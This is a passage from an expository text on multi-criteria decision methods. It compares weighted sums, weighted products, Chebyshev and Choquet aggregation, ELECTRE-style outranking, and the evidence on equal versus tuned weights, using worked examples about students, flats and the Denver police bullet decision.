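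A particular table can need a much smaller K. Here K = 1.5 is enough to put c first, with a total of 0 against −1.5 × 6 + 8 = −1 for a and 9 − 1.5 × 7 = −1.5 for b. So the straight lines, not the addition, kept c from coming first.

The proof also shows that an analyst who sees the table before choosing the curves can make any efficient alternative rank first. The curves should therefore come from the decision maker's answers about exchange rates at different levels, preferably before anyone calculates the totals.

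### Minimising the largest shortfall

Another way to reach c is to replace the weighted sum with the weighted Chebyshev rule. The analyst combines the best score on each criterion into an ideal point, here (20, 19), and measures how far each alternative falls short of it on every criterion. The analyst then multiplies each shortfall by a weight and chooses the alternative whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Wierzbicki, in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, traces the rule to a 1983 procedure by Steuer and Choo.

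| Alternative | Shortfall on criterion 1 | Shortfall on criterion 2 | Largest, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| b | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| c | 9 | 8 | 9 |

A rule that picks the alternative whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest can put any efficient alternative first, given suitable weights. The analyst sets the ideal point slightly above the best score on each criterion, so that every shortfall is positive, and gives each criterion a weight of 1 divided by the chosen alternative's shortfall on it. All of that alternative's weighted shortfalls then equal 1. Because the chosen alternative is efficient, any alternative with different scores is worse than it on at least one criterion and so has a largest weighted shortfall above 1.

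The rule ranks alternatives only by their largest shortfall, so a dominated alternative can tie for first place. An alternative at (11, 10) would tie with c, since its largest shortfall is also 9. Wierzbicki's version breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of the scores. The ideal point also depends on which alternatives are in the table, unless the analyst fixes it in advance. Adding an alternative at (35, 0) would move the ideal point to (35, 19) and put b first instead of c.

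## Rules that limit compensation, and what each costs

A weighted sum may rank specialists above all-rounders even when a school wants to favour all-rounders. Grabisch, in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, gives an example with three students marked out of 20. The school emphasises science, so maths and physics each have a weight of 3 and literature has a weight of 2.

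| Student | Maths | Physics | Literature | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.62 |

A comes first because good science marks make up for a weak literature mark. The school would prefer C, who has no weak subject. Several rules are meant to limit this kind of compensation, but not all of them put C first.

### Multiplying instead of adding

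The weighted product raises each raw score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

Pᵢ = xᵢ₁^w₁ × xᵢ₂^w₂ × … × xᵢₙ^wₙ

For a criterion where lower scores are better, such as price, the analyst divides by that term instead. For the students, the weights are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and the totals are 14.87 for A, 14.62 for C and 12.40 for B. A still ranks first, but its lead over C shrinks from 0.63 to 0.25.

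The main advantage of the product is that the choice of units doesn't affect the order. If the maths teacher marked out of 100 instead of 20, every maths mark would be five times as high and every total would be 5^0.375, or about 1.83, times as high, so the order would stay the same. Max scaling and division by the total also only divide a column by a constant, so the analyst can skip them and multiply the raw scores.

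For the same reason, a third alternative can't change the order of two others. In Pavličić's shortlist, rejecting candidates D and E turned the order A, B, C into C, B, A. An equally weighted product ranks the three C, B, A both before and after.

Tofallis argues that skipping normalisation removes an important source of subjectivity, but analysts still need to consider the exchange rates between criteria. Among the six graduate candidates, the best test score is 19% above the worst, while the best interview score is 150% above the worst. Moving from the worst score to the best therefore raises the product by about 5% for the test and 15% for the interview, even though the test has twice the weight.

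### Why a product still compensates

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Pᵢ = w₁ ln xᵢ₁ + w₂ ln xᵢ₂ + … + wₙ ln xᵢₙ

Taking logarithms of the weighted product totals keeps them in the same order, so the weighted product ranks alternatives exactly as an additive value function with logarithmic curves does. Like any other additive score, it assumes mutual preferential independence. As long as all scores are positive, a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another.

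In the weighted product, the exchange rate between criteria is constant in percentages instead of units. Tofallis shows that raising a score by 1% raises the total by about w%, where w is the criterion's weight. Offsetting a 1% fall in maths therefore takes a rise of about 1.5% in literature (0.375 ÷ 0.25). A point of maths is worth 0.8 points of literature to A, who is strong in maths, and 2.7 points to B, who is strong in literature. In the weighted sum, it is worth 1.5 points to everyone.

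Tofallis suggests choosing between the two rules by asking the decision maker how many units of one criterion they would give up for one more unit of another, and whether they would accept that rate over the whole range of scores. If they would, a sum is suitable. If not, the analyst asks the same questions in percentages, and a yes favours the product. If the decision maker says no again, they need a different rule.

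Market prices can show whether multiplying or adding criteria fits better. Tofallis cites Kondraske's study of 257 diamonds, in which multiplying measures of carat, cut, colour and clarity gave an R² of 0.85 for price, while adding them gave 0.28. A large diamond with poor clarity is cheap, which a sum of the four measures doesn't capture. This is good evidence about diamonds, but it doesn't show that people also value flats or employees multiplicatively.

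### The trouble with zero

Percentages make sense only if a criterion has a real zero. Renumbering the interview grades as 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 can change the winner, as it did with max scaling. For the two candidates in that example, the products of the test and interview scores change from 400 and 390 to 300 and 312, so the second candidate wins instead of the first.

A score of 0 also makes the whole product 0, as it does in the Human Development Index. With the school's weights, a student with marks of 20, 20 and 1 gets 9.5 and beats a student with three 9s. If the 1 drops to 0, the product falls to 0, below that of a student with three 1s. Tofallis doesn't consider this a great limitation, since decision makers would probably reject an alternative with a zero anyway.

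Letting a single zero reduce the whole product to zero is reasonable when the zero means that something essential is missing, but min-max scaling gives the worst alternative on each criterion a zero. If the admissions committee applied it before multiplying, four of the six graduate candidates would score 0, including F, who comes first under every scaling of the weighted sum.

Tofallis also recommends multiplication for combining a panel's ratings. A judge who never gives more than 9 out of 10 is in effect using a different unit, which doesn't affect the ranking by products if the judge's marks are all lower by the same percentage. But multiplication gives a hostile judge more power. If five judges all give a candidate 8, the arithmetic and geometric means are both 8. If one of them changes the mark to 1, the arithmetic mean falls to 6.6 and the geometric mean to 5.3. A 0 would make the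 geometric mean 0, whatever the other judges gave.

### Minimum requirements

The school could instead require at least 12 in literature and rank the remaining students by the weighted sum. This would exclude A and put C first. A minimum is easy to explain, needs only one number per criterion, and prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for a score below it. A minimum for drinking water would also exclude the country in an earlier section that scored 0.9 overall despite having the worst drinking water.

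The drawback is that a single mark can decide the result at the threshold. A student with 18 in maths, 16 in physics and 11 in literature fails, while a student with 12 in everything passes. With one more mark in literature, the first student would pass with a total of 15.75, ahead of C. Few teachers can mark essays precisely enough to justify giving one mark this much effect.

Excluding every option that scores below a minimum is appropriate when the requirement itself is strict, for example when the law forbids letting a flat without a fire exit. In other cases, the minimum is often a round number that nobody can defend against a slightly different one. Above the minimum, good scores still make up for poor ones.

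Setting minimums on several criteria can eliminate almost all alternatives. If 80% of alternatives meet the minimum on each of ten criteria, and the criteria are independent, only 11% meet all ten. An alternative that narrowly misses one minimum is rejected even if it is otherwise excellent.

Additive scoring can include a minimum requirement. The analyst can give every literature mark below 12 a value so negative that no science mark can make up for it. The value function is still additive but jumps at 12. A steep curve, like the one suggested earlier for drinking water, would avoid the jump.

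### A cap instead of a cliff

In *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch and Roubens define a veto differently, as a criterion whose score the total can never exceed. The simplest rule that makes literature a veto takes the lower of the weighted mean and the literature mark. The table shows the results for a student with 18 in maths and 16 in physics.

| Literature mark | Weighted mean | Minimum of 12 | Literature as a cap |
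|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.50 | rejected | 11.00 |
| 12 | 15.75 | 15.75 | 12.00 |
| 16 | 16.75 | 16.75 | 16.00 |
| 18 | 17.25 | 17.25 | 17.25 |

With the cap, a small change in a mark never causes a sudden jump in the overall score, and the three students rank C, B, A. But when the cap applies, the other subjects stop counting, so a student with 20, 20 and 12 ties with a student who has 12 in everything. The school also has to be sure that a 12 in literature is as good as a 12 overall, because the rule compares the two directly.

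### Weights for combinations of criteria

Grabisch's own solution gives a weight to every combination of subjects as well as to each subject. These weights form a capacity, which earlier authors called a fuzzy measure. The empty set has a weight of 0, all the criteria together have a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a set can't lower the set's weight. A set's weight is the total for an alternative that has a perfect score of 1 on every criterion in the set and 0 on the rest.

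| Subjects | Weight in the capacity | Sum of the separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.45 | – |
| Physics | 0.45 | – |
| Literature | 0.30 | – |
| Maths and physics | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Maths and literature | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Physics and literature | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The separate weights keep the school's ratio of 3:3:2. Maths and physics together get far less than the sum of their separate weights because students who are good at one are usually good at the other, so the two marks are partly redundant. A science and literature together get more than the sum of their separate weights because the school values the combination.

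The Choquet integral uses these weights to calculate a total in layers. The lowest mark counts in full, because the student reaches it in every subject. Each step up to the next mark is multiplied by the weight of the group of subjects that reach that higher mark.

| Student | All three subjects | Next step | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 1 | 6 × 0.50 (maths and physics) | 2 × 0.45 (maths) | 13.9 |
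| B | 10 × 1 | 2 × 0.90 (physics and literature) | 6 × 0.30 (literature) | 13.6 |
| C | 14 × 1 | 1 × 0.90 (physics and literature) | – | 14.9 |

C now comes first. If the weight of every set equalled the sum of its members' weights, the calculation would give the ordinary weighted mean. Other capacities can give the lowest or the highest score.

The integral can be treated as a different weighted sum for each order of the marks. For a student like A, whose best subject is maths and worst is literature, the effective weights are 0.45 for maths, 0.05 for physics and 0.50 for literature. For a student like B, with the opposite order, they are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Within each order, marks still compensate for each other at a constant rate, but the rate jumps when one mark overtakes another.

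### When the Choquet integral is necessary

Ranking the three students doesn't require such an elaborate rule. A criterion's overall importance in a capacity is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to a set's weight across all the orders in which criteria can be added one at a time. Grabisch's figures imply Shapley values of about 0.29 for maths, 0.29 for physics and 0.42 for literature, so literature has the greatest overall importance despite having the smallest separate weight. An ordinary weighted sum with these values as weights gives C 14.7, A 14.1 and B 13.9, the same order as the integral.

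The integral is needed when the value of one subject depends on another. The following table compares A with three more students under the same capacity.

| Student | Maths | Physics | Literature | Choquet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 13.9 |
| D | 18 | 10 | 16 | 16.3 |
| E | 8 | 16 | 10 | 12.5 |
| F | 8 | 10 | 16 | 11.6 |

Among students strong in maths, the school prefers the one who is better at literature, but among students weak in maths it prefers the one who is better at physics, perhaps because it wants some evidence of scientific ability. These preferences violate preferential independence, so no additive value function can represent them, even if its component functions are nonlinear.

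The Choquet integral can also rank a balanced alternative first when no weighted sum of the same scores would. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, compare alternatives that score (0.4, 0.4), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two criteria. If each criterion alone has a weight of 0.3 and the pair has a weight of 1, the balanced alternative gets 0.4 and the others get 0.3. Applying a curved function to each score before summing could produce the same order, so an analyst who only wants to favour balance can keep the weighted sum.

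### The cost of setting a capacity

To define a capacity on n criteria, the analyst must set 2ⁿ − 2 numbers. Grabisch and Roubens describe a simpler version that allows interactions between pairs of criteria but not between larger groups. The table shows how many numbers the analyst can choose freely under each rule.

| Criteria | Weighted sum | Choquet with pairs only | Full Choquet |
|---|---|---|---|
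| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

Grabisch and Labreuche describe a way to get these numbers by asking a decision maker to compare imaginary alternatives that are completely satisfactory on some criteria and unacceptable on the rest. There are eight such alternatives with three criteria and 1,024 with ten.

Analysts can also fit a capacity to overall judgements that people have made. Grabisch and Roubens warn that with too few judgements, many capacities may fit equally well, and the computer may return one with implausible weights near 0 or 1. An algorithm by Grabisch reduces this problem by staying close to a plain average wherever the data provide no information.

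Practitioners often reduce the number of criteria before applying the Choquet integral. A Japanese study of printed colour images, which Grabisch describes as the integral's first application, had 15 criteria. A full capacity would have needed 32,766 numbers, so the researchers grouped the criteria into three factors and used the integral within and between the groups.

The Choquet integral also needs directly comparable scores across criteria, because it sorts them. In *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral*, Marichal proves that the integral is the only rule that meets four conditions, one of which is that the result stays consistent when the analyst rescales all the criteria in the same way. Rescaling only some criteria can change the ranking.

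For instance, if stricter maths and physics teachers took six marks off every student, a weighted sum would still rank the students A, C, B. The Choquet totals would become 10.9 for A, 10.7 for C and 9.4 for B, so A would overtake C even though the students' relative performance in each subject had not changed.

### Counting support in pairs

Outranking methods avoid common scales by comparing two alternatives at a time. The best known are the ELECTRE methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. In a simple version, one alternative outranks another if two conditions hold:

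1. The criteria on which it is at least as good have enough weight together, for example 70% of the total.
2. It isn't too far behind on any single criterion. The largest deficit allowed is called the veto threshold.

Without the veto, A outranks C with 75% of the weight, because A is ahead in maths and physics. A and C each outrank B, also with 75%. The order is therefore A, C, B, the same as under the weighted sum, even though critics of compensation recommend this rule.

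A is only one mark ahead of C in physics but five marks behind in literature, and the count does not reflect the size of these gaps. If A's literature mark fell from 10 to 0, A would still outrank B and C under the count. Under the weighted sum, A would tie with B, well behind C.

A veto restores some of the lost information. If the school doesn't allow a deficit of more than four marks, A no longer outranks C, who is five marks ahead in literature. C doesn't outrank A either, because C is ahead only in literature, which has 25% of the weight, so the two students are incomparable. A is also incomparable with B, while C still outranks B.

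This outcome may accurately reflect the school's uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whom to admit. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to publish an index. Greco and colleagues mention studies that applied ELECTRE to urban planning and low-carbon performance, and point out that the method doesn't produce a single figure for each unit it compares. The veto also has an abrupt threshold. If A had 11 in literature, the deficit would be exactly four marks and A would outrank C again.

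### Cycles and reversals

Weighted counts can form a cycle, like the one among three flats in the section on compensation. Consider an index of three countries:

| Criterion | Weight | Order of the countries |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | X, Y, Z |
| Health | 0.35 | Y, Z, X |
| Environment | 0.25 | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y with 65% of the weight, Y beats Z with 75%, and Z beats X with 60%.

Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries*, turn such counts into a complete ranking. Their rule scores each possible ranking by adding up the support for every pair in it, and the highest score wins. The ranking X, Y, Z scores 1.80, from 0.65 for X over Y, 0.75 for Y over Z and 0.40 for X over Z. The next best is Y, Z, X with 1.70. The rule thus overrides the weakest majority, the one for Z over X.

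Without Y, however, Z beats X by 60% to 40%, so including Y reverses the order of the other two countries. Fixed endpoints can't prevent this, because the rule doesn't use scales. Methods that turn ELECTRE's outranking relations into a complete ranking can have the same problem, since an alternative's place may depend on which others it outranks.

The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from 6 for three countries to more than 3.6 million for ten, so indices that cover many countries need special algorithms to find the best ranking.

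In return, these rules work with crude data. They need only the order of the alternatives on each criterion, so it doesn't matter whether grades run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 4. Greco and colleagues quote Dasgupta and Weale, who ranked countries by a Borda score in 1992 because they thought many countries' data were too poor to rely on the size of differences. The weights can also express importance, as Munda and Nardo wanted in their earlier paper on weights. But when the data are good, these rules still ignore the size of differences, which most decision makers would want to use.

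### What counts as non-compensatory

Authors apply the label "non-compensatory" to rules that have little in common. *Working with Non-compensatory Composite Indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and colleagues, 2024) describes the geometric mean as the simplest non-compensatory index. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) call the same mean partially compensatory, which is more accurate. In the Human Development Index, which uses a geometric mean, a country can still make up for poor schooling with a higher income.

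Greco and colleagues think the term "non-compensatory" needs more careful discussion because so many indices have been proposed under that name. But their wider definition has a similar problem, because it covers the PROMETHEE methods as well as the Borda score. In PROMETHEE, the strength of a preference can rise gradually from 0 to 1 as the lead on a criterion grows. An alternative's final score is the weighted sum of its preferences over all the others, minus the weighted sum of their preferences over it.

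If the strength rises linearly with the lead and reaches 1 only when the lead equals the whole range of scores, every point of a lead counts equally, and the final scores rank the alternatives exactly as a weighted sum does. With a range of 20 marks for each subject, students A, C and B score 0.16, 0.06 and −0.22, and the difference between any two of these scores is 3/20 of the difference between the students' weighted means. The definition of what Greco and colleagues call "generalized non-compensatory composite indicators" therefore includes simple additive weighting.

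## How often simple sums go wrong

Many of the failures in earlier sections come from small tables built to produce them. In practice, the effects may be small. Removing a bid seldom changes the order of the remaining bids in a real tender, and the old and new formulas of the Human Development Index rank countries almost identically. Psychologists have found that sums with crude weights predict some outcomes better than experts do. Whether this also holds for choosing a flat or a supplier depends largely on how much the criteria conflict.

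### Predicting grades and diagnoses

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test with psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The criteria were GRE score, grade average and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Faculty members later rated 111 of the students. An equally weighted sum of the three z-scores had a correlation of 0.48 with these ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no relationship. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, but Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

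The table gives the correlations from five such comparisons. The figure for random weights is the average correlation over 10,000 sets of weights, which were random except that each criterion counted in the right direction. The regression weights were those that best fitted part of the data, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
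|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and random weights at least matched them. Dawes argues that people are good at picking criteria and knowing which direction is better, but bad at combining them. A sum combines them consistently, and weights close to the best ones give nearly the same totals.

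Regression beats equal weights only when there is enough data, which Dawes puts at 15 to 20 observations per criterion. It clearly did better in the study of patients, which had 11 criteria and 78 patients per criterion, but slightly worse in the Illinois study, which had ten criteria and nine students per criterion.

The evidence is narrower than it looks from the five rows, because two of them concern the same students. Also, the values of the ellipses came from a formula that treated size, eccentricity and greyness alike, so equal weights were bound to do well.

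A single good criterion can also predict better than a sum. In another study that Dawes cites, 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and classified 74% correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. According to *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017), adding a second predictor with equal weight can make predictions worse. For example, if two uncorrelated criteria correlate 0.5 and 0.1 with the outcome, their equally weighted sum correlates only 0.42 with it. Hogarth and Karelaia derive the conditions under which one variable predicts the better of two options more accurately than equal weights or regression.

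### Predictions are not preferences

All these studies test how well a sum predicts an outcome, not how well it matches someone's preferences. A student's later grades can show that a set of weights was poor. But a tenant who cares four times as much about quiet as about size isn't predicting anything, and equal weights would misstate what the tenant wants.

Dawes recommends sums even when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's eventual "professional self-actualization". This is reasonable if test scores, grades and references are all signs of the same underlying promise. It is much less convincing when people want each criterion for its own sake, as with size and quiet.

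### When the weights hardly matter

Suppose two towns each have five flats for rent. Both towns have the same five sizes and the same five scores for quiet, but the scores are matched to the sizes differently. The totals are first for weights of 0.6 on size and 0.4 on quiet, and then for 0.4 on size and 0.6 on quiet.

| Flat | Size | Quiet, town 1 | Total (0.6, 0.4) | Total (0.4, 0.6) | Quiet, town 2 | Total (0.6, 0.4) | Total (0.4, 0.6) |
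|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 5 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

In town 1, larger flats tend to be quieter, with a correlation of 0.83, and both sets of weights give the order A, B, C, D, E. In town 2, the correlation is −0.99, and switching from one set of weights to the other changes the order from A, B, C, D, E to D, E, C, B, A.

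Moving 0.2 of the weight from size to quiet changes a flat's total by 0.2 times the difference between its two scores. In town 1 this difference is similar for every flat, so every total changes by about the same amount. In town 2 the difference ranges from −6 for A to +7 for E.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for two criteria with the same spread. If the person's true weights are w and 1 − w, and r is the correlation between the criteria, the correlation between the true totals and equally weighted ones is

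√[(1 + r) ÷ (2 − 4w(1 − w)(1 − r))]

For someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the results are:

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

In 1975, Einhorn and Hogarth worked out how poor the match can get with more criteria. If there are k criteria and every pair has the same correlation r, the squared correlation between equally weighted totals and totals with any other non-negative weights is at least

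(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With four criteria and r = 0.5, this is 0.625, so the correlation is at least 0.79 whatever the true weights are. McClelland reports that Einhorn and Hogarth concluded that estimating weights is not worth the trouble in most regression problems, where researchers can usually score the criteria so that they rise together. But with eight criteria and r = −0.11, the guaranteed minimum correlation falls to 0.17.

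### Why choices leave conflicting criteria

McClelland objects that people rarely face a hard choice when the criteria agree. In town 1, flat B dominates C, D and E, so a tenant choosing one flat can delete them. That leaves A, which is larger, and B, which is quieter. In any table with two criteria, if one efficient alternative beats another on the first criterion, it must lose on the second, because otherwise it would dominate the other alternative. The efficient alternatives are therefore in opposite orders on the two criteria, even if the criteria have a strong positive correlation in the full table.

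On the frontiers McClelland considers typical, the correlation between the two criteria is between −0.73 and −1. If the correlation is −0.93 and a person's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equally weighted totals account for only 12% of the variance in that person's totals.

With more criteria, the conflict can be spread among them. The average correlation between k criteria can't be lower than −1 ÷ (k − 1), which is −0.33 for four criteria. Six budgets that a Massachusetts school board considered for four subjects reached this limit, since more money for one subject meant less for the others. The average can be positive even when every alternative is efficient, although McClelland holds that it must be negative. If four criteria agree perfectly and a fifth runs the opposite way, every alternative can be efficient, yet six of the ten pairs of criteria have a correlation of 1 and four have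 −1, an average of 0.2.

McClelland also calculates how much value is lost by using the wrong weights, which a negative correlation doesn't measure. Suppose the efficient alternatives lie on a quarter-circle, with scores from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best alternative scores 0.95 and 0.32, for a total of 0.79. Equal weights select the alternative that scores 0.71 on both criteria, so its true total is 0.71, or 90% of the maximum. Reversing the weights selects an alternative with a true total of 0.47, or 60% of the maximum.

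The loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Equal weights always keep at least 92% of the maximum if some alternative is nearly the best on both criteria, but they can lose 47% if the frontier is almost straight. These percentages also depend on where the scales start, so comparing frontiers is more informative than any single percentage. For example, adding 1 to every score turns a result of 90% into 95% without changing the preferences.

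In town 1, for instance, A and B have a correlation of −1, but a tenant who picks the wrong one loses little. B wins only if size has less than a third of the weight, and even when size has a weight of 0.2, B leads A by only 0.4 points.

McClelland also cites the real weights that the Automobile Club of Southern California used to score 24 cars on 11 criteria. Equal weights select a car that scores 59 on the club's weights, while the club's own choice scores 68. Weights based only on the club's ranking of the criteria by importance select the same car as the club's actual weights.

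The objection applies to choosing one alternative or a few. A league table also includes the dominated alternatives, so the correlations in the full table matter, and the ranking may well be insensitive to the weights.

### The Denver police bullet

Dawes and McClelland both use a decision about Denver police ammunition as evidence. In 1974 the police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, but opponents argued that it caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The winning bullet was better at stopping attackers than the old one and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

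Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights. But since the new bullet dominated the old one, it was an improvement at any weights. The weights mattered for the choice among the best bullets. Of 80 bullets, Dawes reports that eight were efficient, and McClelland finds that only three could win a weighted sum:

| Weight of stopping effectiveness | Winner's score for stopping | Winner's score for avoiding injury |
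|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. For someone who would weight stopping effectiveness at 0.7, the middle bullet scores 0.45 and the third bullet scores 0.70.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how one lists the criteria. Dawes mentions stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The last two were almost perfectly correlated, and McClelland's calculation uses only injury. Weighting all three equally would give stopping effectiveness a weight of one third, close to the point where the first two bullets tie. Equal weights were therefore not neutral, though they may have been a sensible compromise between groups that disagreed.

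### Agreement with other methods

The 1998 study *Multi-attribute decision making* ran eight methods, including the simple sum and more elaborate ones, on random tables and compared their results on twelve measures of similarity. Four versions of the analytic hierarchy process came closest to the simple sum. ELECTRE differed most, followed by the weighted product, although ELECTRE matched the sum more closely on the top-ranked alternative. The rankings differed more when there were many alternatives. The researchers had adapted ELECTRE to tables of exact scores, so the study did not test its ability to handle rough data.

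The study used the simple sum as its reference because, according to Ciardiello and Genovese, it is so simple. Closeness to the sum therefore does not measure accuracy. A method that corrected a fault in the sum would look worse on this test than one that copied the fault.

Ciardiello and Genovese compared the sum with TOPSIS, which uses distances from an ideal and a worst alternative. They generated 50 random tables for each of the 12 combinations of 25, 50, 75 or 100 alternatives with 3, 6 or 9 criteria. TOPSIS came closest to the sum with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps on all the criteria, and was furthest from it with the Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest gap.

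Algebra explains the closeness under the Manhattan distance. On each criterion, an alternative's gap to the best score and its gap to the worst add up to the whole range, so its total distances from the best and the worst have the same sum, T, for every alternative. TOPSIS divides the distance from the worst by T, and that distance is the weighted sum minus a constant. TOPSIS with this distance therefore ranks alternatives exactly as a weighted sum of the same normalised scores does. The small differences in the experiment arose because the researchers used vector scaling for TOPSIS and no scaling for the sum.

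### Tests of scaling methods

Chakraborty and Yeh, in *A Simulation Comparison of Normalization Procedures for TOPSIS* (2009), tested four scalings with equal weights on random tables from 4 × 4 to 20 × 20, using 10,000 tables of each size. They gave each scaling a third of a point for every other scaling that produced the same ranking. Vector scaling agreed with the others most often and min-max scaling least often, with max scaling and division by the total in between. Agreement fell sharply as the tables grew.

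This doesn't make vector scaling the best choice for a simple sum. The test used TOPSIS, and a scaling scores higher in it when similar scalings are also tested. Vector scaling, max scaling and division by the total tend to agree, as they did for the six graduate candidates, so min-max scaling was the only one of the four without a close match. The index also counts only identical rankings as agreement. Twenty alternatives can be ranked in more than two billion billion ways, and two rankings that differ only in the order of the last two count as complete disagreement.

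Vafaei, Ribeiro and Camarinha-Matos (2022) examine the simple sum in *Assessing Normalization Techniques for Simple Additive Weighting Method*. They propose metrics for choosing a scaling and apply them to a small supplier-selection case from earlier literature. According to Wątróbski, they compared max, min-max, division by the total and vector scaling. They say their approach makes results more accurate, but one small case can't establish that, and no statistic calculated from the table can show how much of one criterion the buyer would trade for another.

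Random tables are a doubtful guide to real decisions. Ciardiello and Genovese drew every score independently, so their criteria are uncorrelated, whereas criteria rise together in many country indices and conflict on a typical shortlist. With 100 alternatives scored this way on three criteria, only about 14 are efficient on average. Most of the ranking therefore concerns alternatives that nobody would choose, and two methods can agree well overall but disagree about the winner.

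### A simulation with a right answer

The simulation in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It assumes that a person has true weights but makes random errors when stating them, and measures how good the resulting decisions are. Weights from stated ratios, such as "twice as important", did better than weights from a rank order when the errors were small or moderate, and equally well when they were large. Both did substantially better than equal weights in every case.

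The study favoured SMARTER's formula for turning a rank order into weights over another called rank-sum. For three criteria, rank-sum gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which are less unequal than SMARTER's.

These results support McClelland's view that getting the order of the weights right avoids most of the loss. But the simulation assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, whereas the experiments on ranges showed that people adjust their weights too little when a range changes. The simulation may therefore overstate how well stated ratios perform.

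### Checking a particular ranking

Since the risk varies so much between tables, the analyst has to check each one. McClelland's procedure is to list the efficient alternatives, try all the weights that the person might plausibly hold, and calculate the loss from using one set of weights when another is true. The analyst needs to vary the scaling at the same time.

The six graduate candidates from the section on scaling show why. F wins under both max scaling and min-max scaling, with either the stated weights or equal weights. Suppose the committee raises the weight of the college rating from 20% to 25% and reduces the others in proportion. F still leads D under max scaling, by 0.838 to 0.827, but under min-max scaling E comes first with 0.578 and F drops to third with 0.552. An analyst who changed only the scaling, or changed the weights only under max scaling, would not have seen the winner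 change.

The margin between the leading alternatives is easier to judge in raw units. With the stated weights, F's lead over the runner-up equals 1.2 interview points under max scaling and 1.5 under min-max scaling. If another interviewer had given F a 6 instead of an 8, D would have won under max scaling and E under min-max scaling. A committee that doesn't trust its interview ratings to within two points should treat the leading candidates as nearly tied.

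Correlations show which weights deserve the most attention. Among these six candidates, the college rating and GPA have a correlation of −0.98, so the balance between their weights largely determines who benefits. With min-max scaling and the stated weights, one college point is worth 0.30 grade points. E overtakes F when the college rating's weight reaches 23%, which makes a college point worth about 0.36 grade points. The committee could discuss how many grade points a college point should be worth, and its answer would be more useful than testing another hundred random sets of weights.
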